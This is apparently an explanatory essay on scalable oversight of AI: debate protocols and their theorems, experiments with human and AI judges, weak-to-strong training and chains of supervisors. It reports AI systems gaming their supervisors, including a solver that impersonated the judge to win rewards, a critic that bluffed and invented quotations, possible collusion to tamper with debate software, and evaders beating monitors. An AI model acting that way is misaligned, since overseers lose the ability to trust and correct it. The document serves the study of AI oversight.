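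The risk from errors in the model can easily exceed the risk stated in the proof. Suppose the AI system proves that its grid has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in a given year if the model is right. The engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important, in which case the risk of collapse would be 10 per cent. Their overall estimate is then about 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the figure in the proof. A better proof wouldn't change this estimate, and searching for the cheapest plan that passes could increase the risk, because the search favours plans that pass because of the model's mistakes.

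The specification has a similar weakness. "No household loses power for more than an hour" is easy to write formally, but a plan could satisfy it by making electricity too expensive for most people to use. The engineers can add rules against high prices and other harms they have thought of, but nobody has a formal definition of harm that would cover the rest.

These objections are much weaker against narrow guarantees. A proof that a program never reads a certain file, or that a chip runs only approved code, needs no theory of human welfare and only a modest model of the hardware. Such a proof doesn't show whether the grid plan is wise, but it could limit what the system that wrote the plan can do.

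The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is looking for guarantees of this general kind. Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs, founded it with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. They argue that testing can find failures but can't show that a whole class of failures is absent. Their model is cryptography, where codes were repeatedly broken and repaired until researchers defined security precisely and designed methods that met the definition. RESI also wants to find out which guarantees are impossible, and whether guarantees for single components still hold when people combine the components into larger systems. Its first topics may include verification and delegation.

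Cryptographers had an advantage because they could define a secure message without defining a good one. But most of their guarantees assume that certain problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. Researchers relied on another hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for a quarter of a century before AI systems refuted it. A guarantee against a much more capable agent is therefore safer if it doesn't depend on such assumptions. Freivalds' test and the sum-check protocol don't need them, as long as the prover can't predict the verifier's random choices.

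## Debate between two strong agents before a weaker judge

Interactive proofs need an exact formula, but whether the plan for the electricity grid is safe depends partly on human judgement, for which nobody has a formula. A verifier can only ask a person questions. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the main theorems about interactive proofs fail when a computation has to consult a black box, as it does when it relies on a person's answers. Adding a second prover that competes with the first can make efficient checking possible again.

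### The original game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Each states an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The game is mainly meant for training AI. Two copies of a model play it many times and the winner is rewarded, so the model should learn to give answers that withstand an opponent's criticism. This works only if, in the paper's words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

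Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, which may be long after the judge first felt sure.

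This debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches. A full case would include every consideration and every reply, which is far too much to read. But each debater has a reason to attack the other's weakest point, so if that point holds, the rest probably would too.

Counting primes shows more exactly how the dispute narrows. Suppose one debater, the proposer, claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It must give a count for each half of the range, and it claims 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Its opponent, the critic, knows that the second count should be 10 and picks that half. The proposer must then split that half and count again, and the critic keeps picking the part with the wrong count, first 75 to 99, then 88 to 99, 88 to 93 and 91 to 93. The sixth choice leaves the proposer defending the claim that 91 is prime,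 which the judge can refute by dividing 91 by 7. For the primes below a trillion, 40 choices would be enough.

Irving and colleagues proved that debates like this can solve any problem in PSPACE, if both sides play perfectly and the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question. A single prover can do the same with an interactive proof, but in a debate the judge only has to settle the last small point, which can be a matter of human judgement.

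The proposer must commit at every step. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued about which digit a picture showed, before a judge program that saw only six of its pixels. The honest side won 89 per cent of the time if the liar had to name its false answer in advance, but only 74 per cent if the liar could adapt its story as it went.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

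The critic in the prime-counting example has to know which half contains the error, so it has to count the primes itself. The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can do this. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a liar can exploit that limit. Beth Barnes described this problem, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020, after it had come up in practice.

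*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that also uses primes. A fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If the number is the product of two large enough primes, no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Suppose the proposer claims that such a number is prime, and argues for this by dividing the range of possible factors into 100 intervals and claiming that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters have run the fast test, so both know that the argument is wrong, but neither knows which interval contains a factor.

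The critic can only guess which interval contains a factor. If one in 100 does, the critic has a 1 per cent chance of picking it. The proposer then splits the chosen interval into 100 more, and the chance of following the error through both rounds falls to one in 10,000. The debate will almost certainly end on a true claim, so the proposer will win.

The critic could insist that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, every part of the long argument that anyone inspects holds up. In this example, the critic could explain the fast test instead. But a critic that recognises a bad engineering plan from long experience may have no such proof to offer.

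### Writing out every step

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate, the proposer writes out its whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The critic points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

The method suits long documents in which a few words can do great harm. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the work, gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected official who drafted laws for New York State. A few phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who voted for them didn't notice. In a debate, an equally skilled opponent of Moses would show the legislators the phrases that mattered.

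The honest side can always win with little more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Obfuscation fails because every step is written out in a form the critic can check.

People often disagree about a step, so the proposer predicts how human raters will split on it. Suppose a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, excluding studies with clear flaws. The proposer excludes one study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a flaw in it. If the critic objects, raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

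A proposer could cheat by shifting each of 1,000 predictions by a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody would notice the individual shifts, but together they might reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore covers only arguments that don't magnify such errors too much. If no prediction is off by more than ε, the probability of a "yes" must change by less than Kε, for some constant K. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K² instead of with the length of the argument. Even at K = 1, however, the constants in the published protocol would require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step from the judge.

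Having to write out the full argument is a more basic limitation, because an AI system may reach its answer in far fewer steps than a person needs to follow it. If the system takes a million steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another million, the full argument has a trillion steps. The proposer could instead write out its own million steps and explain only the one that the critic disputes, for a total of two million. But the critic would then have to find the error among steps that neither debater may be able to check, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

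*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a remedy in which the critic sets the proposer a related problem to which it secretly knows the answer. In the example with the 100 intervals, the critic could choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask which interval contains a factor of the product. If the proposer couldn't say, it would have no basis for its claims about the original number. This remedy works for some kinds of problem but not others.

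### Estimating instead of finding the error

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, the critic does not have to find the error. The critic, called the estimator, estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The proposer, called the prover, chooses a part, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that part into smaller ones. The process repeats until a person judges a single small claim. The prover receives a larger reward for identifying a larger error in the estimates, and rewards are higher in later rounds.

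Suppose that one of the 100 intervals contains a factor. The estimator puts the number of false claims at one and gives each of the 100 claims a 99 per cent chance of being true. Whichever interval the prover picks, the estimate will probably be only one percentage point too low, so the prover will earn almost nothing. It could earn much more by pointing to the false claim, but it doesn't know which one is false.

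An honest prover with a true argument knows the answer to every part. If the estimator wrongly rejects the conclusion, the prover picks the part with the worst estimate and traces the error through smaller parts until the estimator contradicts either itself or the human judge. This works only if some estimate is badly wrong. When a conclusion needs all 100 parts to be true, a dishonest estimator can reject it by giving each part a 99% chance of being true. The judge can't distinguish these estimates from the honest ones in the factoring example, so the protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are true.

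Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover to find a stable argument, meaning that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fixed. The original preprint's definition of stability contained an error that affected the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as co-authors.

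The theorem guarantees that a good estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, but it doesn't show how to build one. The proof constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find it some other way. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 512 for three parts and about 10^89 for 99. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the estimator's strategy may have to be tailored to one prover.

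### Checking a random piece of evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol in which the critic picks a part at random. Suppose an AI system claims that a statistical assumption in a social science project it has carried out is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if at least 50 of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

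The proposer says that 66 papers support the assumption. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so the proposer has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Even a critic that doesn't know which reports are false has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of finding one by picking a paper at random.

If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false report could change the result. Checking one report at random would find the false one only one time in 50. The critic can then object that the claim is too sensitive to errors, and the proposer loses even if all 50 reports are true.

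| Papers said to support the claim | False reports if the claim is wrong | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | at least 50 | at least 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | at least 17 | at least 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | at least 6 | at least 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | at least 1 | at least 2% | 50 |

Judging whether a paper is correct may itself be hard, so the protocol has several levels. Before it begins, the parties agree on a limit for the sensitivity, ρ, and a rule for combining the parts, such as a majority vote.

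1. The proposer states its answer to the question.
2. It splits the question into q parts and answers each of them. It loses at once if these answers, combined by the agreed rule, don't give the answer it has already stated.
3. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the parts. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the proposer loses.
4. Otherwise, the critic picks one part at random. The proposer now has to defend its answer to that part, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
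5. After d levels, the human judge answers the one small question that remains. The proposer wins if its answer is the same.

To calculate the sensitivity, the critic gives each part a weight. It makes the sum of the weights as small as possible, provided that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is the sensitivity, which mathematicians call the fractional block sensitivity. In the example, it takes errors on 17 of the 66 papers to overturn the claim, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If a conclusion needs all of its 100 parts to be true, a single error overturns it, so each part gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 100.

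The critic picks each part with probability proportional to its weight. If the proposer's answer is false, its false answers to the parts must have a total weight of at least 1, because correcting them would overturn the conclusion. The critic therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The proposer must then defend that answer at the next level, so the judge catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

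With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. An honest proposer that has a suitable argument and knows the answers never loses, so one loss justifies rejecting the claim. About 300 runs, each ending in one human judgement, catch a false claim with 99 per cent probability. Checking everything would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million. With d levels, the number of judgements grows as ρ^d instead of q^d.

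The critic must understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which parts are false, so the proposer gains nothing by obfuscating. The guarantee also holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, so training should be easier than for prover-estimator debate, where one side's best strategy depends on the other's.

The restriction prevents debaters from winning with some true claims. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, has a sensitivity of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for the rest. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because people should distrust an argument that relies on many imprecise judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. That is good advice about evidence, but a plan can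 also be fragile. If a power grid survives a storm only when all of its 50 emergency switches work, an accurate argument that it will survive may have to be just as sensitive.

### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol needs close to the minimum number of answers. They considered a checker who sees every part of the argument at every level, has an honest critic's help and can choose each question based on earlier answers. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, a checker who is right 90 per cent of the time still needs at least 0.8ρ^d answers, where d is the number of levels. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 52 answers.

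The proof uses a set of answers that the checker will probably miss and that would reverse the conclusion if they were different. Such a set exists however the checker chooses its questions, so if it asks too few, it will usually give the same verdict whether the conclusion is true or false.

These totals include answers the critic works out itself by predicting what the judge would say. Doubly-efficient debate can work with a single human judgement if people's answers are consistent, but its critic may have to answer all q^d small questions to find the error. The lower bound therefore applies to the combined work of the critic and the judge.

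It also assumes that the only way to use human judgement is to ask for it. Interactive proofs get around such limits by using the formula that produces the answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with a person, because it would require reading the "code" of human judgement, but they leave open whether some weaker kind of access could help.

### How little the judge has to read

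*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and the transcript that the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

The debaters hold the whole debate. One of them then writes out, step by step, the calculation that a judge who had read everything would use to reach a verdict. The other points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. If there are m steps, identifying the wrong one takes log₂ m bits. The judge reads those bits and three more, which give the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits in total.

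Every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the size of the question. The judge can't do much better. If a judge reads 19 bits, choosing each one based on the previous ones, there are only about half a million positions the judge could ever read, across all possible values of those bits. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least 20. Letting the judge choose at random reduces this minimum by at most about three bits.

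These 20 or so bits don't contradict the lower bound of Li and colleagues, because the debaters here have unlimited computing power. Nearly everything the judge reads is the location of the error, which the critic has to supply. A critic with limited computing power has no location to give when it faces an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much the judge would have to read in that case.

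### What the theorems take for granted

Under the rules of Li and colleagues, an honest proposer is sure to win only if the judge is always right about the final small question. If the judge made random mistakes on 1 per cent of these questions, an honest proposer would have a 95 per cent chance of losing at least once in 300 runs, so a single loss would no longer show that a claim is false. The judge could count losses instead, but would need more runs to tell true claims from false ones, because in 300 runs the proposer would lose about three on average if the claim were true and at least seven or eight if it were false.

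More runs don't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time, because a proposer can build its case on that mistake. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggest a majority vote of several judges, but this wouldn't correct an error that most people share.

The theorems also require questions that break down into parts a person can judge. People can sometimes do this without understanding the terms involved. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the debaters agree on three statements about "functors" and dispute a fourth, and someone who has never heard of functors can still see that the fourth follows from the other three. But much expert reasoning uses concepts that nobody can reduce to rules like this, and a much more capable agent may use concepts that people lack.

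The judge must also be able to recognise a fair way of splitting the question. If the proposer left 40 unfavourable papers off its list, every report about the rest could be true and the conclusion still false.

The debaters must also oppose each other and be roughly equal in ability. If one is much stronger, it may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues make them equal by using two copies of the same model, but two copies might also share aims that matter more to them than winning. The rules give them no reason to cooperate, since only one can win, but a capable enough pair could tamper with the software that runs the debates so that both win every time. Irving and colleagues reply that either debater could win by exposing the other's attempt, but a debater would do this only if it would rather win the debate than let the tampering succeed.

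The protocol of Li and colleagues may avoid the risk of collusion between two AI systems. Its critic only calculates weights and makes a random choice. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary program that people trust could do both, so the proposer would have no second AI system to collude with.

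## How well weaker supervisors do against stronger agents

The theorems about debate assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly, but real judges have prior beliefs and respond to style as well as substance. To measure how much this affects verdicts, researchers use questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. They let a more capable AI system argue its case, then count how often the judge is right.

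The first experiments gave mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. A year later Julian Michael and colleagues found that debates did help when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Those debates closed a gap in information, which is easier than closing a gap in skill. Later experiments found smaller benefits when the judge could see everything. Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to show that training models to debate could make their judges more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024).

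### Debates judged by people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant first picked the more likely of two statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words, and the participant chose again.

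The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions. Among those who judged a debate alone, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In another condition, a single copy of the model argued for one of the statements, whether true or false, and the participant could question it. Accuracy did not improve in this condition, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The rise to 57.6 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages imply that only about 92 people judged a debate alone, and they started below chance, so random guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50 per cent. With so few people, even 57.6 per cent is compatible with guessing. The case for debate is stronger when it includes the participants who read a debate before discussing it in a group, whose accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent before the discussion began. Across both conditions, only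 about 61 per cent of people were right after the debate, though that is better than chance.

Participants' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right three-quarters of the time, but made up only 28 per cent of the total. Combining individual verdicts into votes weighted by confidence gave an accuracy of 65 per cent. Group discussion added nothing to what people had learned from the debate.

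Debate improved the accuracy of AI judges weaker than the debaters only slightly, or reduced it. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that chance could explain, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they learned little from a debate. Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start from a false belief, which debate rarely corrected. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most responsive of the large commercial models, went from 4 to 20 per cent correct, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse.

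### What makes a critic useful

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when an AI judge benefits from debate. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared these verdicts with the ones the judge gave after hearing only the proposer, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

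| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone by the stronger model | Solved alone by the judge | Points gained from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% | 65% | 7 to 14, depending on the instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% | 59% | None detected |
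| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% | 52% | None detected |

The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and it was no better in the two unsuccessful pairings. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which judges benefited. Qwen3.5-122B helped its judge with a lead of less than 9 percentage points, while Qwen3.5-35B didn't help despite a lead of 13.

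The judge also had to check what the critic told it. In the successful pairings, judges who reached a correct verdict had nearly always worked through the problem themselves. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge and heard only from the proposer, it worked through the problem in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts. With a critic, that fell to 31 per cent, and in the rest it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

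Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. A second adviser defending its own solution didn't have this effect in the programming tests. A single critique gave almost all the benefit. Without the later rebuttals, the judge reached the same verdict in at least 94 per cent of cases.

A wider capability gap makes the critic more likely to notice errors the judge would miss, but it also makes the critic's objections harder for the judge to check. Checking is easier for programming problems and puzzles, because the judge can often work through a counterexample that it would never have found.

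### Rhetoric that helps either side

A judge who hears sound arguments from both sides can still choose the side that presents its case better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used AI-written debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Without changing the facts of the story, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by adding length, jargon or logical fallacies, or by relying on the judge's first impressions. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit.

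The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether that side's answer was right or wrong. With a shift of this size, an honest side that would normally win 60 per cent of the time would win about 51 per cent if only the liar used such rhetoric, and about 69 per cent if only the honest side did. Liu and colleagues didn't test debates in which both sides used it, where the effects might cancel out.

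None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect alone. The researchers also kept a rewritten argument only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and turned none against it, so the result doesn't apply to rhetoric in general. But training selects arguments in a similar way, because a model rewarded for winning will produce more of whatever has worked on its judge, and it can try far more than 64 variations.

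### Training a stronger model with a weaker judge

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, a model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Flash Lite could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the solver soon overtook it.

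When the judge saw only the solution, the solver's rewards kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. The solver started adding comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training, it did so about 90 per cent of the time. The judge also became more superficial, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, giving it less reward the more the judge rewarded the solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver kept its gains. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when rewards were based on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between training with a fallible judge and training with correct answers, or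 about 45 per cent.

Keeping the gains matters more than the slightly higher peak. Developers who have no correct answers to check against can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. With debate, they would lose less accuracy if they stopped too late.

Debate also gave the critic a reason to exploit the judge. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Telling the critic to be honest made little difference. It was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but it was rewarded when the solver lost, and by the end it rarely conceded.

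They also tried a much weaker judge, removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed and invented quotations, and often fooled the judge. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored most of the lost accuracy. Rebuttals made no difference to the verdicts Elasky and colleagues measured, but they can apparently matter when the judge is very weak and the players keep learning.

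A further test separated knowing the truth from getting the judge to accept it. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it directly for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too slow to change its mind, and in either case an honest and capable critic would not have been enough.

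Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment of similar design, in which the solver also became more accurate but exploitation of the judge grew worse. The critic in that experiment learned to win with spurious objections. The experiment used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve, and limited how much the model could reason. It is unclear which of the differences protected the judge in the DeepMind experiment. Both experiments used mathematics, where a judge can at least try to work out the answer. A judge of policy advice or engineering plans would often have no equally reliable way to check it.

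### Learning more than the supervisor knows

A strong model may not need accurate supervision if it can work out what its supervisor meant. Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training GPT-4 on answers from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, mistakes included. GPT-4 usually outperformed the weaker model. On language tasks, it came close to GPT-3.5's level when the training also encouraged it to keep its confident answers where they contradicted the weaker model's.

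The OpenAI experiments measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the student gets 72 per cent when trained on the teacher's answers and 80 per cent when trained on correct answers, the student has recovered 12 of 20 points, or 60 per cent of the gap. In the experiments, the student recovered much less of the gap when it had to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer.

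The student can outdo the teacher because it already has most of the relevant ability from its earlier training. The teacher's labels mainly show it which task to do, and the true pattern may be easier to learn than the teacher's scattered mistakes. Burns and colleagues warned that much stronger models might easily predict human errors and learn to reproduce them instead. Such a student would be the human simulator from the diamond vault example.

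The later work at DeepMind gives this warning some support. The solver learned to exploit the judge's errors even though it could have become better at mathematics. What it learned about the judge also carried over to new problems more readily than what it learned about mathematics. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, while each mathematical problem needs somewhat different skills. A few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

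Another approach is to train the weak supervisor before it labels anything. In 2025 Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li did this using debates between strong models. This could help where the supervisor lacks knowledge, but part of its training then depends on the stronger models.

### People and AI systems checking together

People could also supervise with an AI assistant, or use either their own judgement or the AI's, depending on which is more reliable in each case. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people voting without help got 62.5 per cent right, while Claude Sonnet, an AI model, got 65.3 per cent.

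On 12.7 per cent of all the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have scored 78 per cent. But across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human or AI answers, even the best rule for choosing between them did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone.

In a study by Shi and colleagues, people were less useful as a check on an AI when it assisted them. One method of assistance showed them three candidate answers from the model, each with a short reason. With this assistance, the human groups' accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on questions the model got wrong. It rose on questions the model got right, so total accuracy hardly changed and would have hidden the problem. A second method of assistance showed the same pattern, though the researchers didn't design the comparison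 to establish cause and effect.

Help may do less harm before the work begins, when people are deciding what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) split the planning of a website into small multiple-choice questions, which users could also answer with "don't know". With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting plans met 55 per cent of the user's requirements, compared with 36 per cent after an ordinary conversation. Google's coding tool met 46 per cent without asking anything, so the gain over the better alternative was 9 percentage points. Another AI model simulated most of the users. It had the full list of requirements and may have been more consistent than a person.

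### Separate ratings for supervising and evading

Engels and colleagues tried to predict how supervision changes as the capability gap grows. They gave each AI model two Elo ratings, one for supervising and one for evading supervision, because a model may be better at one than the other. They fitted these ratings to the results of games between many pairs of models, then compared the ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

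| Game | The supervisor's task | Supervisor's success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden functions in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI system in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is barely better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin, although it makes debate look by far the safest of the four games. Random play would almost never win the other three. The figures are for a supervisor that can use intermediate supervisors if that improves its chances.

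The trends may be more informative than the percentages. In Debate, more general ability raised a model's rating as a judge but had almost no effect on its rating as a debater, presumably because the two debaters were equally matched. In Backdoor Code, evaders gained more from general ability than supervisors did, so a supervisor whose general ability rose as fast as the evader's would still fall behind. Engels and colleagues conclude that a good method of oversight should give the supervisor an initial advantage and make extra ability help the supervisor more than its opponent.

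All the evaders were models instructed to play a part, and a model with its own reasons to avoid supervision might behave differently. The estimates for large capability gaps also assume that the fitted lines continue in the same direction.

### Chains of supervisors

In nested oversight, people supervise an AI system only slightly more capable than themselves. Once they trust it, that system supervises a stronger one, and so on. Each gap in capability is smaller than the gap between people and the strongest system, but every step has to succeed.

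Suppose the final system is 400 points above the people in general ability, and every point of general ability adds one point to both the supervising and the evading rating. With n equal steps, each supervisor faces a system 400/n points more able than itself. Let A be the supervisor's built-in advantage, meaning how much higher its rating would be than that of an evader with the same general ability. By the Elo formula, each step succeeds with probability

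p = 1/(1 + 10^((400/n − A)/400)),

and the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ if the steps are independent.

If the supervisor has no built-in advantage, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9.1 per cent of the time. Adding an intermediate supervisor to split the gap into two steps of 200 points lowers this to 5.8 per cent, because each step succeeds only 24 per cent of the time and both must succeed. If supervisors have a 400-point advantage at each step, a single step succeeds half the time. Two smaller steps succeed 76 per cent of the time each, so both succeed 57.7 per cent of the time.

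| Steps | No advantage | Advantage of 400 points | Advantage of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |

A chain helps when the supervisor has a large enough advantage at equal ability and the total gap is wide enough. For a gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only if the advantage is more than about 174 points. For a gap below about 240 points, two steps never beat one, because the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. The required advantage shrinks as the total gap grows, but it never reaches zero. A supervisor might gain this advantage from work that is easier to check than to do, or from records that the other system can't alter.

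Dividing a very large gap into smaller steps can greatly improve the odds and still leave them poor. With a gap of 2,000 points and an advantage of 400, a single step succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts. The best chain, which has ten steps, succeeds 6.4 per cent of the time.

Developers may also have to repeat the process, and Engels and colleagues point out that the chance of keeping control falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. If each chain has a 1 per cent chance of failing disastrously and developers build one every month, the chance of at least one disaster passes 50 per cent after 69 months, or less than six years.

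### When supervisors make the same mistakes

The success rate of a chain is pⁿ only if the steps are independent, and AI systems with similar training may well fail in similar ways. For two steps with the same success rate p, the chance that both succeed is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With p = 76 per cent, this gives 57.7 per cent at ρ = 0 and 69 per cent at ρ = 0.6. If the two steps always fail together, it gives 76 per cent. Shared failures improve the odds because a chain that fails twice is no worse than one that fails once. They also favour longer chains. Four steps with an advantage of 400 points would succeed 85 per cent of the time if they always failed together, compared with 52 per cent if they were independent.

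This benefit disappears if whatever the systems have in common also makes each step less likely to succeed. A supervisor that shares a blind spot with the system it checks will miss more, which lowers p. Flaws could also build up along the chain. If the first of four steps succeeded 85 per cent of the time, and each later step was five percentage points less reliable because the previous supervisor had missed a flaw, the chain would succeed only 36 per cent of the time.

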